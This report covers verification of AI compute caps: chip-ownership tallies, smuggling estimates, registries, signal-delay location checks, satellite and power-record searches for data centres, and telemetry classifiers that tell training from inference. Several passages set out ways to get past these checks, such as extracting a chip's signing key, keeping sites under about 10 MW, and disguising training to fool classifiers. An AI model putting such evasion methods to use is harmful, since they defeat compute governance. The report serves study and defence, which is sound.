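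"Traced" also seems to cover only seven companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million H100-equivalents. The ownership version of Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds about 850,000 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and 550,000 for xAI. Together these make 15.7 million, exactly the traced total. The remainder would then contain everyone else, including Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents, dozens of smaller cloud companies and many government-backed projects.

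So most of the 4.5 million is probably not missing, though nobody has itemised it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of it and leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, but they don't list the owners this work would identify.

Even the large owners' shares are estimates. Nvidia says that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' reports, then checks whether each share fits the company's total capital spending. CoreWeave allows a better test because it publishes its power capacity and has published its chip count. At typical rental prices, Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's fleet implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion the company earned.

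The remainder is much less certain than either of the numbers used to calculate it. An error of 5% in the total of 20.2 million would be about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had overstated both the "other" category and the world total by about a million because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly.

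Chips sold also outnumber chips in use because they take time to start operating. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The other 4 million were in warehouses, with server assemblers or in half-finished data centres. An inspector who counted only running chips would find a gap almost as large as the whole remainder, even if everyone was honest and made no mistakes.

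Counting chips by owner also leaves out who uses them and where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad, which US rules generally allowed as of early 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced a separate database of chip locations on its *AI chips* page, based on customs records. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the ownership data, China's share is a little under 6%, or about 9% with the smuggled chips discussed below. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the two databases measure different things over different periods.

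Epoch AI, which last updated its sales data in November 2026, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the remainder would be 11 million if its share stayed the same.

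### How accurate the count would have to be

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a strict cap on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A million H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is three times the loosest cap and six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. To rule out a violation by counting alone, a verifier would have to get the number of unaccounted-for chips below the number that could break the cap.

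| Cap on training compute (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 1.6% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.0016% |

A violator willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips. Today's public estimates can't rule out a violation of even the loosest cap, since the Oracle correction alone was three times the 325,000 in the first row. For the tighter caps, no estimate based on revenue and average prices could plausibly be accurate enough, so a verifier would need a list of individual chips.

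The remainder overstates the danger in one way, because it adds up chips that may belong to thousands of unconnected owners. Someone would still have to gather those chips or link them over a network, though small sites are hard to find. The remainder understates the danger if a known owner doesn't have all the chips attributed to it. Both problems have occurred in practice.

### What smuggling reveals about the method

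In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gave people a reason to hide where chips were going. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours stricter controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced generation.

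Epoch AI assumes that none of these smuggled chips came from Nvidia's largest customers. In Koopmanschap and Barten's balance, they would therefore be among the 3.36 million chips with other owners, and even the top of the estimated range fits within that figure. The 3.36 million holds up as an upper limit on smuggling, but it could not reveal that smuggling was happening, because a front company's accounts look much like those of an honest small cloud provider from outside. Most of what is known about the smuggling comes from prosecutors and reporters.

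One of the larger cases did involve counting chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it took inventory of Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

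Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. One starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing from legitimate supply chains, about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Megaspeed and a case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for almost 90% of that. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but they say explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI lowers the figure to account for such doubts, then divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become public, which gives a median of 530,000.

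That share is close to a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Working backwards from the median gives about 130,000 H100-equivalents for the allegations after the discounts. The total would then be 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10%, and about 160,000 if it were 80%. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from this rate, which nobody can measure without finding the undetected smuggling.

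The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, with orders ranging from dozens of chips to 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by an assumed volume for each, between 204 and 12,000 chips a year in normal periods, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

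Epoch AI then combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. The combined range is narrower than either original because a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This narrowing assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true uncertainty is likely somewhat wider than the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

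There are two other main public estimates. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made one for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it through 2025. Epoch AI compares both with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
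| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

For the whole period, Epoch AI's median estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents. About half of the gap in H100-equivalents therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI thinks they moved about as many Blackwells as older chips in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

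The overlap between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces a more independent check based on demand, which works backwards from the compute China would need to train and run its models.

### Registries and inventories

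A registry would list individual chips instead of estimating their total number. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Each chip would get a serial number at the factory, and its owners would have to report every later step, from testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could then follow up on any chips left unaccounted for, using their serial numbers and last reported locations.

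Because the stock grows so fast, a registry of new chips alone would soon cover most of the world's compute. If growth stays at 2.5-fold a year, a registry started in January 2027 would by January 2029 cover about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. The older chips would still amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and registering them would depend on declarations and searches.

The registry also has to record the real buyer. FDD Action notes that TSMC has come under investigation because some of its chips were found in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, which would violate US export controls. Even a perfect count at the factory would have listed those chips under the wrong customer.

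Inspectors can test a registry by visiting data centres and counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that they also install cameras, so that chips they have counted can't leave unnoticed, and says that this could start immediately if the country lets the inspectors in. They wouldn't have to check every chip. Megaspeed's imports had a shortfall of 37%, so if someone had picked ten of the chips at random and asked to see them, the chance of finding all ten would have been about 1%. If the shortfall were only 1%, a random sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time.

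Without cameras, a count only shows which chips were present on the day of the visit. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts that order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled to China. Who does the counting also matters, because Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group.

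### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also help to prove where it is without a visit. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

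distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

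A slow reply proves much less. One that takes 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,500 kilometres by fibre, so it could be in southern China or next door behind a congested network. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, but can't prove that it isn't. It is also least useful near borders. To show that a chip 100 kilometres from a border is on the right side of it, a landmark beside the data centre must receive a reply within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. But a rough location may be all that a rival state is willing to reveal.

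A smuggler gains nothing by adding delay, since that only makes the chip look further away. Forwarding the landmark's message to China and back takes too long. The *Mechanisms* study explains that the serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies while the chip worked in China. According to the study, chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the method. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would show the registry that it was missing but not where it had gone. Some honest owners' chips would also fail to reply, because they had broken down or were still in their boxes.

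*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the idea, reports a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. The timing method has therefore been tested in a laboratory, but the demonstration provides little evidence of how well the key would survive an attack by a government with physical possession of the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

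The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism for verifying their location. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), was looser and would have accepted signal-delay checks, regular on-site inventories, or certificates from an American company in control of the chips. A June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would first order a study of which mechanisms could reliably detect diverted chips.

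The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. According to an export-control briefing on Mondaq, a companion version then went into the Senate's annual defence bill as part of a package of amendments. The public record up to October 2026 does not show it becoming law. Congress usually settles the defence bill in December and can drop provisions like this one in the final negotiations.

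Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the checks, warning that adding location features to every exported chip would give attackers a new way into the systems that use them. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear that the US government could switch off customers' chips, but not the narrower worry about bugs in the location software.

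In December 2025, Nvidia described software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips, including their location. It could help an honest cloud company show that its chips are where it said they were, but a smuggler would not install the software.

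## Finding and measuring data centres from satellite images and public records

Sales records can identify a chip's owner without revealing where the chip is. But thousands of AI chips need a building and large power and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. Anyone can buy satellite images of this equipment without the consent of the owner or the owner's government.

Analysts can usually estimate a data centre's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4 if they already know where it is. Finding a data centre that nobody has mentioned is much harder, and the main public evidence on how well analysts can do this is one small test.

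### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) presented a public database of 13 large American sites. A year later, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads.

Analysts usually start work on a site from written sources. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

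Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels ten metres wide, are sharp enough to date the land clearing and the roofs. To count fans, analysts buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. They then calculate:

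IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

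Permits provide a separate estimate of a site's power demand. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, because these pollute, and the permit gives the generators' number and size. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much smaller. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

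The remaining steps convert power into computing speed:

chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

H100-equivalents = chips × peak speed per chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. When the analysts know the number and model of the chips, they calculate the power from the chips instead, which gives a more reliable figure. Usually they don't, so they infer the model from Epoch AI's estimates of which chips the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

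That inference matters because chips differ in how much computing they deliver per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for two of the largest American sites work out to about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and 790 at Amazon's New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who measured the power correctly but mistook Huawei's chips for Nvidia's latest would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 2.5.

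Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips, and the power consumption, are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that no satellite can see chips indoors, but argues that the images can be used to follow construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Power has since proved easier to estimate than Heim and Pilz expected. They still seem to be right about the type of chip, since analysts get it from other records.

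### Colossus 2, image by image

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns its chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. These estimates have not changed since June 2026.

The project began in March 2025 with the purchase of an existing warehouse, so the building's shell revealed little. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, enough for roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from 8 September and arrived at the same 200 MW. Later images looked like this:

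| Date | Visible in the images | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Gas turbines connected | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array of large outdoor condensers complete | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The chip counts come from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing describes successive clusters of roughly 210, 220 and 400 MW, which Epoch AI takes to be the power of the AI servers alone. These add up to 830 MW, and Epoch AI's standard 14% allowance for other computing equipment brings the total to 946 MW.

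The figure of 946 MW is based on numbers SpaceX supplied in a filing, and analysts used satellite images only to help judge whether the site had reached them. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, which are 10% and 5% below the filing-based figure. Cleanview, a data firm, separately counted about 59 turbines in May, with a capacity of 1.3 GW. Epoch assumes that most companies' sites need 1.4 times their IT power in total, so those turbines would support about 930 MW of IT power. The chip count is less certain, because Cleanview's estimate is roughly 550,000, a quarter above the number in the filing.

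Without the filing, an analyst could have estimated the number of chips from the cooling. At Colossus 2's 2.15 kilowatts per chip, 850 MW supports 395,000 chips, or about 1.0 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the published figure, but the estimate requires knowing which chips were inside.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in about 80% of cases. For Colossus 2, that would mean a capacity between 680 and 1,320 MW. The error hardly matters for a site this large. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which even divided by 1.4 is more than twice the loosest training cap in the treaty proposals.

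### How far to trust the measurements

The factor of 1.4 may be optimistic. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But it had tuned the model using the reference data, so the model still needs to be tested on sites that weren't used for tuning. Product specifications suggest that the error could reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

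Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors than miscounting it. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed a similar mistake that produced a believable number.

Data centres' average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a total computed from capacity alone is an upper limit. Some images show whether a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears over the cooling fans, which appear because many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments and a turning fan moves in between. Condensed vapour above the cooling towers is another sign. But images of the roof don't show whether the chips are training a model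 or answering customers' questions, and verifiers would need power readings from inside the site even to try to tell the two apart.

Satellite images have been most useful for testing specific claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork did not seem to be nearing completion until around August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but it also moved the data centre's completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

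Colossus 2 prompted a similar check in January 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that imagery suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, although it had supposedly reached 1 gigawatt. In November 2025, Epoch had forecast that the site would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026, but its later estimates put the date between April and June.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at the original Colossus, also in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Overhead images thus revealed that a real AI developer had exceeded a numerical limit, although turbines are far easier to count than chips and xAI made no apparent effort to hide them.

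### How much of the world the catalogue covers

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% figure dates from the launch of Epoch AI's database, when it covered 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 sites, out of about 15 million delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

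Coverage tripled in a year even though the world's stock of chips was growing fast. The original 15% therefore mostly reflected how many sites a small team had examined, and is weak evidence of how many it could find.

Just over half of the world's AI compute is still missing from Epoch AI's database of data centres, a much larger gap than the unexplained remainder in the count of chips by owner. Most of the missing compute is probably in ordinary data centres. The database mainly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount.

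Comparing chip counts by owner with counts by building gives a verifier only a limited check, because the two partly rely on the same data. Epoch AI derives its estimate of xAI's chip holdings from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its estimate of Amazon's partly in the same way. It avoids using those figures to estimate the same sites, but agreement between the two totals for xAI would still be very weak evidence that either is correct.

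### Searching for an unknown site

Nearly all the sites above came with a clue, such as a press release, a permit or a newspaper article. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to searching without one. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a country the size of China would cost at least $140 million. However, a government with its own satellites wouldn't pay by the kilometre, and a sensible search would concentrate on places with enough power for a data centre.

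Software could search satellite images for data centres. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier for this in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it to estimate the smallest facility a satellite search can detect. In the sample, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is too little data to establish a detection rate. Missing all four small sites is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate for such sites as high as 53%. Koopmanschap and Barten report detecting 100% of sites above 10 MW but don't say how many the sample contained. The true rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten, or 90% if there were 30.

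The 10 MW limit is also uncertain because the sample contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier might start to work at 4 MW or at 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report a false-alarm rate, though even one false alarm per thousand buildings would mean a thousand needless visits for every million buildings scanned.

The test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Even some openly built sites lack the main visual clue. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips run hotter. The test is closest to the laboratory level of maturity because it used real facilities but was not a real search.

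### Why small data centres look like everything else

There is also a physical argument for a limit somewhere near 10 MW, and it doesn't depend on Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the cooling equipment changes as a facility shrinks:

| Facility | FLOP in 90 days | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
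| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents, 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers of this kind are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, about the floor area of a supermarket. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a large array beside a small building stands out.

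The data centre stands out less than those percentages suggest. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, and 3% of even one million is 30,000. The data centre is unusual for the size of its towers relative to the building, which a classifier would have to judge from above. A 1 MW data centre has no such mismatch, and the cooling units on a 0.1 MW one look like those on an ordinary shop. A drone or aircraft could take sharper pictures, but they would still show only the outside, and the flight would need access to the country's airspace.

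The number of genuine data centres also grows as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. It estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the count of large sites was probably too low, because their sources missed many Chinese facilities and companies' private ones.

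There is no direct estimate of the number of data centres above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 1,325 to 30,000, but the lower end should strictly be 335, the lowest estimate for sites above 10 MW.

More recent figures are consistent with the broad count. Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, describes a commercial database that listed over 13,000 data centres in 2026, including cryptocurrency sites. Most of these facilities do ordinary computing. An inspector looking for a hidden 1 MW AI cluster would have to rule out thousands of them, as well as any unlabelled building that might contain the cluster.

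### Electricity records

An analyst with an electricity company's customer meter readings could also search for data centres by their pattern of power use, without any photographs. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant.

Other facilities show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses among the 10 MW customers with continuous loads. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual capacities of up to 500 MW. A register of industrial users could rule out many of these facilities, but mining sites would be worth visiting anyway because they also house many processors.

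A 1 MW data centre draws about as much power as some hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 0.1 MW, a data centre draws about as much as millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States alone, and a meter reading cannot distinguish it from them.

Even complete utility records can miss a data centre that doesn't use the public grid. Colossus 2 had the most AI computing power of any data centre in the world in May 2026, but according to Cleanview it took no electricity from the grid and ran entirely on turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. The turbines were plainly visible in satellite images.

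Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with power records for cases like this. They call the two sources independent, so that each would narrow the other's list of candidates. That seems too hopeful for small sites. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets appear on both of their lists of lookalikes at 1 MW, because a building that needs constant cooling tends to draw constant power. Power records are also harder to get, since a verifier can buy images of a rival state but would need its electricity companies to share their records.

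### What fits below the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is three times the European threshold. In a full year it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the American thresholds.

The conversion from power to number of chips is approximate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, so 10 MW would run about 7,700 of them. With the newer chips at Colossus 2, 10 MW supports about 11,800 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to notice can therefore train larger models, even if satellites and software stay the same.

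How much this detection limit matters depends on the compute cap a rule sets. A single site able to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would draw hundreds of megawatts and be hard to overlook if its owner built it openly. But a 3.2 MW site, the size of the largest one that Clymer's classifier missed, could reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The largest could perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The range is their untested judgement of what a determined state could hide, and they consider it very uncertain. They also note that their 10 MW figure rests on a single open analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities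 that published research doesn't reflect.

A verifier would use images to decide where to send inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest adding infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres. A large site needs many specialised components besides AI chips, so a supplier's delivery address could lead inspectors to a building that looks ordinary from above.

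## Telling training from inference by power draw and chip telemetry

Satellite images can't distinguish training from inference, which matters for any agreement that caps only one of them. Inspectors could ask to see the code, but developers are unlikely to show a rival their most valuable secrets. Workload classification instead infers what kind of job a chip is running from side effects such as power draw, temperature and memory use.

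Three groups tested this idea in 2026, at increasing distances from the chip. One read the chips' built-in counters, another clamped a probe to a power cable, and the third simulated a meter for a whole facility. All three recognised ordinary training more than 90% of the time, but their results against disguised training varied far more.

### Why training has a beat

When thousands of chips train one model together, each works on its own share of the data. A chip first runs its text through the model to make predictions (the forward pass), then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Before the next iteration can start, the chips have to combine their results over the network. They draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

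*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, an iteration takes about a second, calculation fills 55–80% of it, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. If all the chips in a 100 MW cluster trained one model, the load would swing by about 30 MW every second or so, and grid operators already worry about swings like this.

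Inference power draw lacks this regular rhythm. A server handles many requests at once, adding new ones and dropping finished ones at every step, so its steps vary in length. Separate servers also don't need to synchronize with one another, so their power fluctuations partly cancel out.

The amount of energy used is a less direct clue than how power draw varies over time. Training on a text takes three times as many operations as running inference on it, and so roughly three times as much energy, but a verifier with a power meter doesn't know how much text the chips processed.

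Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the chips run inference while the model generates attempts at problems. None of the three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads, so their results apply most directly to the older style of training on a fixed set of text.

### Nine counters on the chip

Nvidia chips have counters that continuously track their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second. They cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, and the data flowing in and out. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and the readings contain no model weights or training data.

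The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, a leading data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In almost half of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised what the chip was doing.

They cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They then classified each window with a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees built from labelled examples. The version meant for real use first separates AI from other work, then training from other AI work. The second step uses only patterns over time and leaves out absolute levels of power and memory, which depend on the chip and the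 model.

A simpler test, based on how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, would not have worked. Rahman and Tajdari also measured this ratio for 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them it fell within the range typical of training.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and raised false alarms on 3.1% of the others. That false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A chip running only inference would produce 120 windows an hour, and the classifier would flag between three and four of them as training. A verifier could wait for many flagged windows before acting, but this helps only if the errors are random. If they come from a few unusual kinds of inference, the same customers will repeatedly trigger false alarms.

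The method worked well on new hardware when the classifier was built with data from several chip models. One built with data from eight models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, although the test mostly used familiar jobs. Classifiers built with data from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides of a contest. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Its success depended on what it had already seen:

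| What the classifier had learned from | Share of disguised training it detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workloads only | 0–100%, depending on the disguise |
| Ordinary workloads and other disguises | 43–100%, with an average of 92% |
| All of these and the disguise itself | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest guide to real use, since a verifier won't have labelled examples of a secret disguise. Two of the simpler disguises evaded detection fairly well in that row, with detection rates of 59% and 80%. Rahman and Tajdari designed two other families of disguises using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected 43% of one family, the lowest rate in the row, and 87% of the other, but it had already been trained on similar attacks. When they first tried the informed disguises on the previous round's classifier, detection rates ranged from 6% to 100%.

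They describe this last round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Between states it might be normal, because a government would probably insist on examining any software that could be used to accuse it of breaking a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari have released their own classifier so that others can attack it.

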